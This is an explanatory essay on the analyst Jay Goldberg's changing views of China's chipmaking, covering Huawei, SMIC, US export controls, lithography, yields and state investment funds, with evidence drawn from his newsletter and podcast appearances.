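# Jay Goldberg on China's chip industry, Huawei and SMIC

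## Who Jay Goldberg is and what he is analysing

Jay Goldberg is an American analyst who follows semiconductor companies for investors. He also covers China's electronics industry in a newsletter called Digits to Dollars (D2D). In his work on China, he often writes about Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones and designs its own chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which manufactures chips for Huawei and others. US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, restrict both companies. In 2022 Goldberg expected China to need ten years to make up for the machines it could no longer buy. By September 2025 he thought Huawei would break into advanced manufacturing sooner than most people expected.

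### Career and interests

According to his biography in The Wall Street Transcript, Goldberg earned a degree in Chinese history at Berkeley and then spent almost ten years in China. After an MBA at Chicago, he went into investment banking and then equity research at Deutsche Bank, where he covered wireless and networking companies. He later ran investor relations and corporate development at the chip company Peregrine and worked on strategy for Qualcomm's data centre group. He founded D2D Advisory, a consulting firm for the electronics industry, and hosts The Circuit, a podcast on the chip business, with the analyst Ben Bajarin. In 2025 he returned to equity research, joining Seaport Research Partners.

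Goldberg is a business analyst with long-standing Chinese contacts, not a process engineer. His evidence on Huawei comes from its published accounts, the Chinese-language press and people in the industry. That evidence is good on money, strategy and relationships between companies, but weaker on what happens inside a factory, where he depends on the same rumours and company claims as everyone else.

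He also has a professional interest in the outcome. Huawei's main rival in China is Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI accelerators (chips built to train or run AI models), and Goldberg is Wall Street's best-known Nvidia sceptic. He began covering the company in April 2025 with a sell rating and a target of $100 a share, when the stock stood at $109.20, as Ashraf reported in *Nvidia Gets A Rare ‘Sell’ Rating On Wall Street*. A month later the shares were at about $136, and Sternlicht (2025) reported in *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a ‘sell’ on Nvidia* that he was keeping both the rating and the target. By the start of December the shares had reached $177, up 62% since he began coverage, and Asianet Newsable gave his target as $140. His sell rating still stands. On 10 November 2026, MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO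 Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that only one of the 73 analysts covering the stock rated it a sell.

A strong Huawei would be convenient for someone with that rating, but the rating does not seem to be based on it. In May 2025 he argued that investors had already priced in Nvidia's growth, that its manufacturer had no spare capacity and that US trade policy was chaotic. At the end of November he added Nvidia's $26 billion of prepaid cloud computing, which he saw as close to a rebate for customers, and competition from Google's own chips. Huawei hardly comes up in these accounts of his case.

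### The texts

Six texts carry most of what Goldberg has argued about Chinese chipmaking in public.

- 27 October 2022: ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, the transcript of a panel that Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast, convened on export controls then less than three weeks old. The date is that of the audio version, ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War* (2022).
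- 12 June 2023: Digits to Dollars' *Turning Point in China Semis?* (2023), which reported signs of growth, or at least stability, after the shock of the controls.
- 18 April 2025: ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, a conversation with the trade specialist Bill Reinsch about tariffs, Huawei and enforcement.
- 17 September 2025: Digits to Dollars' *Huawei Deep Dive*, the longest of the six, on the company's history, investments, accounts and chip plans.
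- 13 May 2026: Digits to Dollars' *Are the GPU Sanctions Working?* (2026), on how Chinese AI companies manage without Nvidia.
- 21 July 2026: Digits to Dollars' *省一芯* (2026), or "One Province, One Chip", on the changing funding of Chinese chip companies.

Beyond these six texts, Goldberg sat on a second ChinaTalk panel in 2023, about the aims of the 2022 controls, and the Digits to Dollars archive lists three further China issues between July and October 2025. None of the six dates from between June 2023 and April 2025. In the autumn of 2023, Huawei surprised Washington with the Mate 60, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made despite the controls. ChinaTalk ran an emergency episode on it, *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), but the guests were two other analysts, Dylan Patel and Doug O'Laughlin. The six texts therefore show that Goldberg changed his mind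 about Huawei, but not whether the phone was the reason.

The *Huawei Deep Dive* is free. The China issues of 2026 open with free news items, but their main essays are for paying subscribers. When Goldberg joined Seaport, he announced in Digits to Dollars' *D2D Cont'd* that his posts on finance and stocks would go behind Seaport's paywall for institutional clients, while The Circuit would carry on as before. He wrote that announcement as "I", but the China issues and the *Deep Dive* use "we", and the May 2026 issue carries the copyright of D2D Advisory. Goldberg founded D2D Advisory and writes the newsletter, so it is reasonable to take the "we" as him, though colleagues may have contributed.

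### How a chip gets made

Engineers first design a chip's circuit in specialised software, which produces a file. A fabless company stops there and pays another company to manufacture the chip. Nvidia and HiSilicon both work this way. DIGITIMES describes HiSilicon as the subsidiary through which Huawei designs its Kirin phone chips and Ascend AI accelerators. Huawei has designed chips since 2004, and its flagship accelerator for 2026 is the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI.

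The file then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other people's designs. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest. SMIC, founded in 2000 and based in Shanghai, is the largest in mainland China. In the first quarter of 2023 TSMC took 60.1% of the world's foundry revenue and SMIC 5.3%, according to TechNode's *China's biggest chip foundry SMIC appoints Liu Xunfeng as new chair* (2023). TSMC used to make Huawei's best chips, but SMIC has since taken over much of that work. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a recent Huawei phone, the Mate 80 Pro Max, and found a HiSilicon processor made with SMIC's N+3 process (*Unlock China's Tech Market*).

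Inside the factory, or fab, machines build the circuit one layer at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, deposit new material and start again. On the 2022 panel, O'Laughlin put the total at a thousand steps, and a foundry has to get all of them right. The yield is the share of finished chips that work. In the same discussion, Goldberg distinguished between being able to make a chip and being able to make it commercially. He was sure that some Chinese laboratory could make a wafer of 5nm chips a day, but a commercial foundry needs to make 30,000 wafers a month.

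That "5nm" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The number no longer measures anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer, denser process, which fits more transistors into the same area and usually gets more computation from the same power. The newest nodes in volume production, currently TSMC's, are the leading edge. Older nodes are the trailing edge, which still supplies most of the chips in cars and household appliances.

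China's greatest difficulty is with lithography, the step that projects the pattern onto the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A foundry that has only DUV can still print very small features by splitting one layer into several patterns and exposing the wafer once for each. But every extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs rise and yield tends to fall. SMIC has only DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *Global supply chain* page reported in December 2023 that SMIC had a team working on 3nm chips with DUV alone, and described the task as close to impossible.

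Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Copying one would be very hard. According to Goldberg's *Deep Dive*, each machine in ASML's latest family costs more than $300 million and has 100,000 components from over 1,000 suppliers, many of them the only source of their part. Lithography is also only one kind of wafer fabrication equipment (WFE). A fab needs dozens of other tools for deposition, etching and inspection, and American and Japanese companies lead in many of these.

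The last step is packaging, which turns a bare chip into something that can go on a circuit board. China is strong in ordinary packaging, and MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls the country a leader in assembly, testing and packaging. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins logic chips to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so closely that they work as one system. According to the May issue of Digits to Dollars, the biggest Chinese stock market listing of early 2026 was by a packaging company that began as SMIC's own packaging line.

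Huawei works across several of these stages. It designs chips and puts money and engineers into domestic foundries and toolmakers. Goldberg also cites press reports that it is building its own fabs. He describes Huawei's goal as a complete supply chain under its influence, which would mean doing the work of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia at once.

### The export controls

Some US rules restrict the machines and services Chinese companies need to make chips, which holds SMIC back. Others restrict finished chips, especially Nvidia's, which removes a competitor to Huawei. That effect is one reason people disagree so much about whether the controls work.

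The US restrictions began with individual companies. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to the company. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, traces the move to worries about the security of Huawei's telecoms equipment and then to its business with Iran. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American tools, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei relied on its stockpile for a while, but its revenue then fell 29% in 2021. SMIC was added to the Entity List in December 2020.

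The rules of 7 October 2022 targeted a whole country's capability. They ran to more than 100 pages, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY PODCAST* noted two days later, and restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and American expertise in using that equipment. For logic chips, the threshold was about 14 to 16nm. Martin Chorzempa, an economist on the ChinaTalk panel, pointed out that Chinese companies could already produce at that level, so the rules looked to him like an attempt to push the industry backwards. Goldberg complained that he could not tell what the government wanted to achieve. He thought some provisions would work very well and others would cause trouble.

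Washington has been revising the rules ever since. *New Export Controls!* (Pagoda Capital News, 2023) covered the first revision, in October 2023, which restricted the slower chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 the second Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion write-down. The President later reversed that decision and also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

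Another change, a September 2025 rule, would extend the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. This matters a good deal for Huawei, which has many affiliates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

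Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid. Under the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and tightens the checks that foundries must make on chip designers they do not know. These checks are directly relevant to Huawei, which Goldberg said in April 2025 was still getting wafers from TSMC through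 one intermediary after another.

How much any of this achieves depends on enforcement. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They infer part of this from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of that gap arises because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them, but the prices of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that they contain AI chips. In the April 2025 conversation, Goldberg suggested giving BIS and the Commerce Department a thousand inspectors to enforce the rules they already had.

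## How far behind China's chipmaking is

Published estimates of how far China's chipmakers trail TSMC range from three years to more than ten, largely because people measure different things. Knowing the size of the gap helps in judging whether the export controls work.

### Three meanings of "behind"

The simplest measure is the lag, the time since TSMC first shipped the node that SMIC is shipping now. The catch-up time is a forecast of how many years China needs to draw level. The production gap is the difference in volume and yield.

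The 7nm node shows how the three differ. TSMC began mass production of 7nm chips in 2018, according to *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026). TechInsights found SMIC's first 7nm process, N+1, in a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, a lag of four years. SMIC's second version, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, a lag of five years. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, also puts the lag at roughly five years.

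SMIC can be "five years behind" TSMC and still need "ten years to close the gap", because TSMC keeps advancing. If SMIC advances at the same speed as TSMC, it stays five years behind. If it covers a year and a half of TSMC's progress every year, it gains six months annually and catches up after ten years. In general, closing a lag of L years takes L ÷ (s − 1) years, where s is SMIC's speed as a multiple of TSMC's. If s is 1 or less, the lag never closes. The ten-year estimate is quite optimistic about China, since SMIC would have to advance 50% faster than TSMC to meet it.

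Neither number covers production. Kim reports that Goldman Sachs estimates SMIC's yield on advanced chips at 23% in 2026, while TSMC has exceeded 90% on some designs. At those yields, SMIC has to process about four times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

The lowest and highest estimates come from the same kind of evidence. KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* covered a teardown of Huawei's Pura 70 Pro phone. The three-year figure was based only on the finished chip's performance and ignored yield. The figure also reflected the skill of Huawei's designers, not just the foundry's, because they used wider circuits to get performance comparable to TSMC's 5nm chips. When Taiwanese legislators asked Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the island's National Science Council, about a similar three-year estimate, he thought the gap might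 exceed ten years, especially as TSMC was still developing new processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*.

### Goldberg's position in 2022

On the October 2022 panel, Goldberg spoke mostly about the production gap. He said a laboratory making one 5nm wafer a day would need to produce about a thousand times as much to match a commercial foundry's 30,000 a month. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, agreed and guessed that the whole Chinese academic system could make about as many wafers as TSMC does in three hours.

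Goldberg also said in the ChinaTalk transcript that, after a decade and more than $100 billion of spending, the gap between SMIC and TSMC was "just as wide as it was ten years ago", even though SMIC had been hiring engineers away from TSMC since it was founded. At the end of the discussion he said that the United States had bought itself "a ten-year window". In 2025 he described his forecast from that time more precisely, saying that China's supply chain would need ten years to make up for the equipment it had lost. The forecast is therefore about how long China would take to catch up, and it concerns machines more than chips.

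TechInsights had identified SMIC's 7nm chip three months before the panel met. This disproves Goldberg's claim that Chinese companies had "not actually advanced their ability to manufacture chips at all", but not what he said about the gap, because a company can advance steadily and stay equally far behind. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, whom ITIF quotes, thought Chinese companies had done this and were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier.

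The mining chip was also a fairly weak test of SMIC's commercial ability. A Bitcoin miner repeats one small circuit many times, which makes it easier to make on a new process. A phone processor needs many different circuits and a good deal of built-in memory, and nobody had yet found one made on SMIC's 7nm process.

One of O'Laughlin's two replies to Goldberg's claim was YMTC, a Chinese flash memory maker whose technology roadmap he considered as good as those of Western companies. Goldberg's newsletter, Digits to Dollars, later partly supported this view. In June 2023 it called China's memory companies surprisingly resilient and noted that YMTC was going ahead with 232-layer memory, although its capacity was reportedly very limited. YMTC had caught up technically but still could not produce much, which illustrates Goldberg's distinction. YMTC's progress also shows that his pessimism about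 SMIC did not apply to the whole industry.

O'Laughlin's other reply was that SMIC had "had some grenades thrown in their process along the way". He thought the gap would have been smaller without export controls, which is hard to prove but seems right. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts that the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. The US added SMIC to its Entity List in 2020. Goldberg's ten years therefore included several in which SMIC could not buy the machine that its competitors were adopting. Those years are better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do under the controls than of what they can do with free access to equipment.

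O'Laughlin also pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all subsidised loss-making chip industries until they caught up, and said that China had only just discovered this strategy. Goldberg accepted the pattern but thought the last step, from follower to leader, was much harder than the rest, and that very few economies had managed it.

### The Mate 60 Pro

In June 2023 Digits to Dollars mentioned reports that Huawei would soon use chips of its own design in its phones again, made by Chinese foundries on older processes. Goldberg found it "hard to see how competitive these phones will be" and suspected that commercial success was not the main aim.

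Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with the commentator Bill Bishop that the timing was a deliberate snub. TechInsights took the phone apart and found a HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9000s, made with SMIC's N+2 process. Its *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* described N+2 as the most advanced process TechInsights had seen from a Chinese foundry without EUV that could support a complete phone processor, including its memory cells.

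Dick James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products without EUV, which many people had assumed was necessary. He thought SMIC could reach 5nm and possibly 3nm through repeated DUV exposures, with lower yields and higher costs that the Chinese state might choose to ignore. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that SMIC's N+2 process was similar to TSMC's 7nm process of 2018 and had good yields.

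Goldberg's doubt about the phones did not hold up well. By 2025, he wrote, Huawei was again the top smartphone seller in China, though he was probably right that the company had more than sales in mind. But the phone provided little evidence about his ten-year forecast, which concerned China's ability to make its own chipmaking equipment. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SMIC relied on DUV machines it had stockpiled from the Dutch company ASML before the restrictions took effect. China could therefore produce a 7nm chip and still be ten years behind in making the machines.

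### Why Goldberg changed his forecast

The *Huawei Deep Dive* of September 2025 gives four reasons for expecting a breakthrough sooner.

Goldberg had counted his ten years from the rules of October 2022, but Huawei began replacing foreign suppliers in 2019. Ten years from 2019 is 2029, almost exactly his new date, so the revision would work even if China moved no faster than he had first assumed. The early start cannot have been a complete surprise to him, because a contact had sent him a list of the companies in Huawei's investment arm in 2021. He seems to have changed his mind because of how much Huawei had achieved since then, which he says was more than anyone expected.

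China's chip industry is also repeating work that others have done. Goldberg calls this a "1 to N" problem, in contrast to the "0 to 1" problem of inventing something. SemiAnalysis had made a similar argument about SMIC in 2023. The argument is reasonable for machines, since a Chinese engineer building an EUV tool at least knows that one can exist and roughly how it works. But Goldberg himself said in 2022 that SMIC had spent two decades hiring people who knew TSMC's methods without catching up. The argument also does not fully apply to SMIC's newest processes, because everyone else who makes 5nm chips in volume uses EUV, and a foundry trying to make them with DUV alone has nobody to copy.

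Goldberg's next reason is that Huawei and its affiliates have invested in nearly every kind of equipment and material on his map of chipmaking. This breadth matters because a fab cannot run with one machine missing. But the map doesn't show which of the resulting machines work. He also cites reports that Huawei's foundry partners can still buy American and European tools. That helps them produce chips sooner, but it gives them less reason to use Chinese tools.

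Last, Huawei claims to have a working light source for EUV, and Digits to Dollars adds that Huawei may have found an alternative to Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because it rests on Huawei's own claims and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

Goldberg concludes that Huawei or a close partner will "very likely" unveil a fully domestic leading-edge fab before the end of the decade.

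### What would count as "leading edge"

Goldberg notes that foreign foundries and toolmakers keep advancing, so a fab that would have been at the leading edge in 2025 may not be by 2029. He also saw no clear sign of progress by Huawei in advanced packaging. He expects Huawei to solve this eventually, but TSMC is still developing its own methods.

If "leading edge" means the newest node in volume production anywhere, the forecast requires China to catch up with TSMC in about four years. Nothing else in the *Deep Dive* suggests that Goldberg believes this, and he says that Huawei's tools probably won't match its competitors' soon. More loosely, the term could mean a fab that makes 7nm or 5nm chips using only Chinese machines. That would be a large achievement, though TSMC's 7nm process will be eleven years old by 2029.

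The word "unveil" also makes the forecast loose, because Huawei could unveil a fab that makes only a few hundred wafers a month, most of them bad. By the standard Goldberg used in 2022, that would be closer to the laboratory than to the business. He doesn't give a node, a monthly volume, a yield or the share of machines made in China, all of which a stricter forecast would include.

Huawei's plans show how easily a claim to the leading edge could mislead. The company says it will reach a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4nm-class process by 2031 with LogicFolding, a method that splits a circuit across several bonded layers of silicon. Huawei calculates the density by dividing the total number of transistors by the area of one layer. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, calculated density the same way for an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460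 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target. LogicFolding also depends on very precise bonding, which makes Goldberg's reservation about packaging even more important now than when he wrote it.

### SMIC's latest node, yield and capacity

SMIC's newest process is N+3, which Huawei uses in the Kirin 9030, the processor in its Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as a scaled version of the 7nm process, significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

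Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis cut the chip open and measured it under an electron microscope. They found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. The wires in the lowest metal layer are 32.5nm apart, closer than in Intel's latest laptop chips. Intel can space these wires more loosely because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. Overall, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's process. To print wires so close together, SMIC seems to use a technique that turns each printed line into four.

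The difference is greater when the chips are in use. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster at integer arithmetic than the Kirin's main core and draws 1 watt, while the Kirin's draws 4.5 watts. This gap is due partly to Huawei's design and partly to the manufacturing process.

TechInsights' *Can't forecast?* mocked the excited coverage of N+3. The firm put SMIC four years behind in 2023 and now puts it six years behind. If the lag has grown by two years in about three, SMIC has made about one year of TSMC's progress in that time, and at that rate it will never catch up. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis compete for the same customers and readily criticize each other, yet Ahmad and Wagner also conclude that China is not closing the gap.

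Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further DUV process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process, which was used for chips in Huawei's phones in 2020. They expect the step to N+4 to take longer than the previous step, which took over two years. That would put N+4 in 2028 or later, about eight years behind TSMC.

Estimates of volume differ widely. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), relaying a Nikkei report, put the whole country's output below 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the difference may be because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity rather than output, and new machines take time to reach full use. Supply falls short of demand on either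 estimate, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the shortage a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong, at the government's direction according to Ahmad and Wagner, so supply should eventually depend less on one company.

The yield estimates are just as hard to compare. SemiAnalysis described yields as good in 2023, and Goldman's figure for 2026 is 23%. A single defect can ruin a chip, so large chips have lower yields than small ones from the same process, and a figure for phone processors may not apply to AI accelerators. Goldman expects SMIC to reach 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reported that Goldman expects China's supply of advanced wafers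 to grow by 46% a year and the shortfall against domestic demand to shrink from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035, thirteen years after the 2022 rules.

SMIC's sales are a poor guide to how far behind China's chipmaking is. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company's co-chief executive singled out power, specialty memory and controller chips. Foundries mostly make these on older nodes.

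### Chinese equipment and EUV

The best evidence for Goldberg's revision comes from equipment purchases. In May 2026 Digits to Dollars cited reports that Chinese fabs were buying 30% of their tools from Chinese suppliers, up from the low teens a year earlier. Goldman's figures show a slower change, from 26% in 2025 to a forecast 38% in 2028. The two sets of figures roughly match for 2026 but differ for 2025, so the jump in Goldberg's figures may partly reflect how people counted.

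An average also obscures China's position in the most important machines, the immersion DUV tools that SMIC needs for its 7nm chips. A state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing them by July 2026, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Luke James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, Chinese makers would need 36 years to replace the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

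The Chinese machines are also less capable. Tom's Hardware reported that the best of them is comparable to a 2008 ASML model designed for 32nm chips. SMIC might use it for 28nm production by 2027, but chips below 10nm would need a redesigned machine and several more years.

EUV is further off, although China has made more progress than many outsiders thought. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) relayed a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which revealed a prototype that former ASML engineers had built under false names, partly with components from older ASML machines. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reported that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The builders were still struggling to match Zeiss's optics, which counts against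 the suggestion that Huawei had found a substitute.

Huawei no longer hides its interest in EUV lithography. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with just over 15 watts of power. That is far less than a commercial machine needs, and a weak source exposes wafers slowly. The company needs another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled the excitement over a Chinese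 DUV machine a few years earlier, but had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

On these timetables, neither kind of Chinese lithography machine is likely to be making advanced chips in volume before 2030. Huawei could still show off a domestic fab by then, with a handful of new DUV machines or an EUV prototype, which would make Goldberg's forecast correct as he worded it. But the fab probably could not produce 30,000 good wafers a month.

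## What state support has and has not bought

On the October 2022 panel, Goldberg estimated that China had spent more than $100 billion on chips in a decade without getting better at making them. It still lacked capable equipment makers and its own chip design software, he told ChinaTalk. Its one success was in fabless companies. It had thousands of them, but they were "as dependent on TSMC as everyone else". On this account, China had built up the part of the industry that Washington could most easily cut off, because fabless companies need outside foundries to make the chips they sell.

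This led Goldberg to argue that if China is making expensive mistakes, the United States might do better not to interrupt and to let it spend another $200 billion the same way over the next decade. He offered this as a reasonable argument, without quite recommending it.

### Was the money wasted?

Goldberg didn't break down his $100 billion. The best-known source of state money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the central government set up in 2014. It raised 138.7 billion yuan that year and 204.1 billion in 2019, about $48 billion in all, according to Fortune (2024). The rest of Goldberg's total would have to come from local funds, tax breaks and cheap loans. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* found that only 26% of government guidance funds had reached their target size by 2021, and that only about a third had invested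 in anything. So $100 billion is a believable figure for what governments promised, but they may have spent a good deal less.

*Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) reports that Beijing wanted domestic production to supply 40% of the chips used in China by 2020, but it supplied 16%. Goldberg's claim was still too sweeping, because at least one state-backed company, the flash memory maker YMTC, was a technical success. The Big Fund invested in 23 chip companies between 2014 and 2019, and it backed both YMTC and SMIC, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

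O'Laughlin thought it was too early to call the money wasted, because subsidised losses had come before success in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If China followed that pattern, which he took from the book *Tiger Technology*, its losses in 2022 would be a poor guide to its position in 2032. He also thought Beijing would be willing to earn no financial return on $100 billion if the money produced a chip industry.

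Goldberg's answer is that few followers ever become leaders. This is somewhat persuasive, because three successes don't show how often subsidies fail, and all three countries could buy American technology while they caught up. But Beijing may not need its chip industry to lead. An industry that stays several years behind can supply much of what China wants, as Goldberg came to argue about Huawei.

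His idea of letting China carry on with its mistakes looks better for equipment than for chips. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in the journal American Affairs, argues that Chinese fabs had little reason to use inferior domestic tools while they could buy foreign ones. After the 2022 controls gave them a reason, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura replaced American suppliers at SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, and learned from running their machines in production. By this account, a decade of subsidies had not achieved this. The article is hostile to the controls and relies heavily on unnamed industry contacts, but its explanation makes sense. Leaving China alone would, however, have let SMIC keep buying the best foreign machines.

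### How state money became design companies

In June 2023, Digits to Dollars said that state money usually goes through venture funds. Government bodies join these funds as limited partners, so they provide money but leave the choice of companies to the funds' managers, who invest on commercial terms. Goldberg credited this arrangement with greatly increasing the number of fabless companies.

A fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to earn anything, while a design company mostly needs engineers, software and a foundry willing to take its orders. A fund manager who has to return investors' money within a few years will usually prefer the design company, and can afford to back several.

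The Big Fund holds minority stakes in more than 70 companies, many of them investment funds, according to Sayari, which maps corporate ownership. Through three layers of holdings, it reaches 2,793 entities. Its second-largest shareholder is the state tobacco company. The fund favoured factories over design, and Sayari cites an estimate that 67% of the fund's investments went to manufacturers. The thousands of design companies probably got more help from the many other funds with state money in them.

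Central and local government venture funds channelled $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private funds cluster on the rich coast, but government funds also operate in poorer regions, often under local officials. If every locality wants its own chip company, the country will end up with many similar ones.

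"Commercial terms" may also be too generous. State-backed investors supplied 20% of the money in Chinese-currency funds in 2014 and 41% in 2023, according to a venture adviser quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. RAND, the American research institute, argues that the system rewards companies for political positioning, sometimes more than for commercial performance. In the same June 2023 issue, Goldberg mentions an academic survey in which venture funds found government partners frustrating.

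TechInsights' *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* takes a more favorable view of the many start-ups. China lets thousands of competitors in, most fail to make a profit, and a few giants survive, as happened with smartphones. That could well happen with chip designers. But the survivors will need someone to make their chips, and designers that Washington has cut off from TSMC now compete for SMIC's limited capacity.

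### Listings, venture money and the provinces in 2026

In the May 2026 issue of Digits to Dollars, Goldberg reported that start-up funding rounds were picking up again, having fallen from about one a day three years earlier to almost none in 2025. Yixing Intelligence, for example, had just raised 1.5 billion yuan to build an AI accelerator. More chip companies were also listing on the stock market. Goldberg took this as a sign that the government had finished "re-directing" capital.

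Goldberg named four new listings and invited readers to spot a pattern in which companies were getting funded. One makes test instruments for the chip industry, one packages chips and one builds servers and data centre systems. Only the fourth, which makes analogue parts for wireless devices, resembles the typical small chip company of the earlier boom. Four companies are too few to prove a trend, but funding does seem to be shifting toward companies closer to manufacturing. Two other planned listings fit that pattern. XPHOR, a photonic chip company, hoped to raise 2.43 billion yuan to expand capacity, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). CXMT, which runs its own memory fabs, planned to raise about 29.5 billion yuan.

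Venture investors get their money back mainly through stock market listings, which are partly a government decision. Trivium China reported in *Get ready for more tech IPOs in 2026 and beyond* (2026) that the new five-year plan would formalise fast-track approval for promising technology companies. A busy stock market is therefore stronger evidence that Beijing wants these companies to list than that their chips are good. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang compares the financing of Chinese technology to a children's game in which players pass a flower around and whoever holds it when the drum stops loses.

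In January, Caixin Global's *Semiconductors Deserve Long-Term Investment in Beijing's Push for Self-Sufficiency* (2026) described venture capital leaving chips for nuclear fusion, commercial space and robotics. The recovery in investment that Goldberg saw in May may be recent, or it may depend on companies the state favours.

The July issue of Digits to Dollars is titled "One Province, One Chip", though its free news items are mostly about CXMT's listing and an AI conference. Local governments are committing money to chips. TrendForce has reported a new fund of about 10 billion yuan in Shenzhen and a group of funds worth 18 billion yuan in Wuhan, both covering semiconductors.

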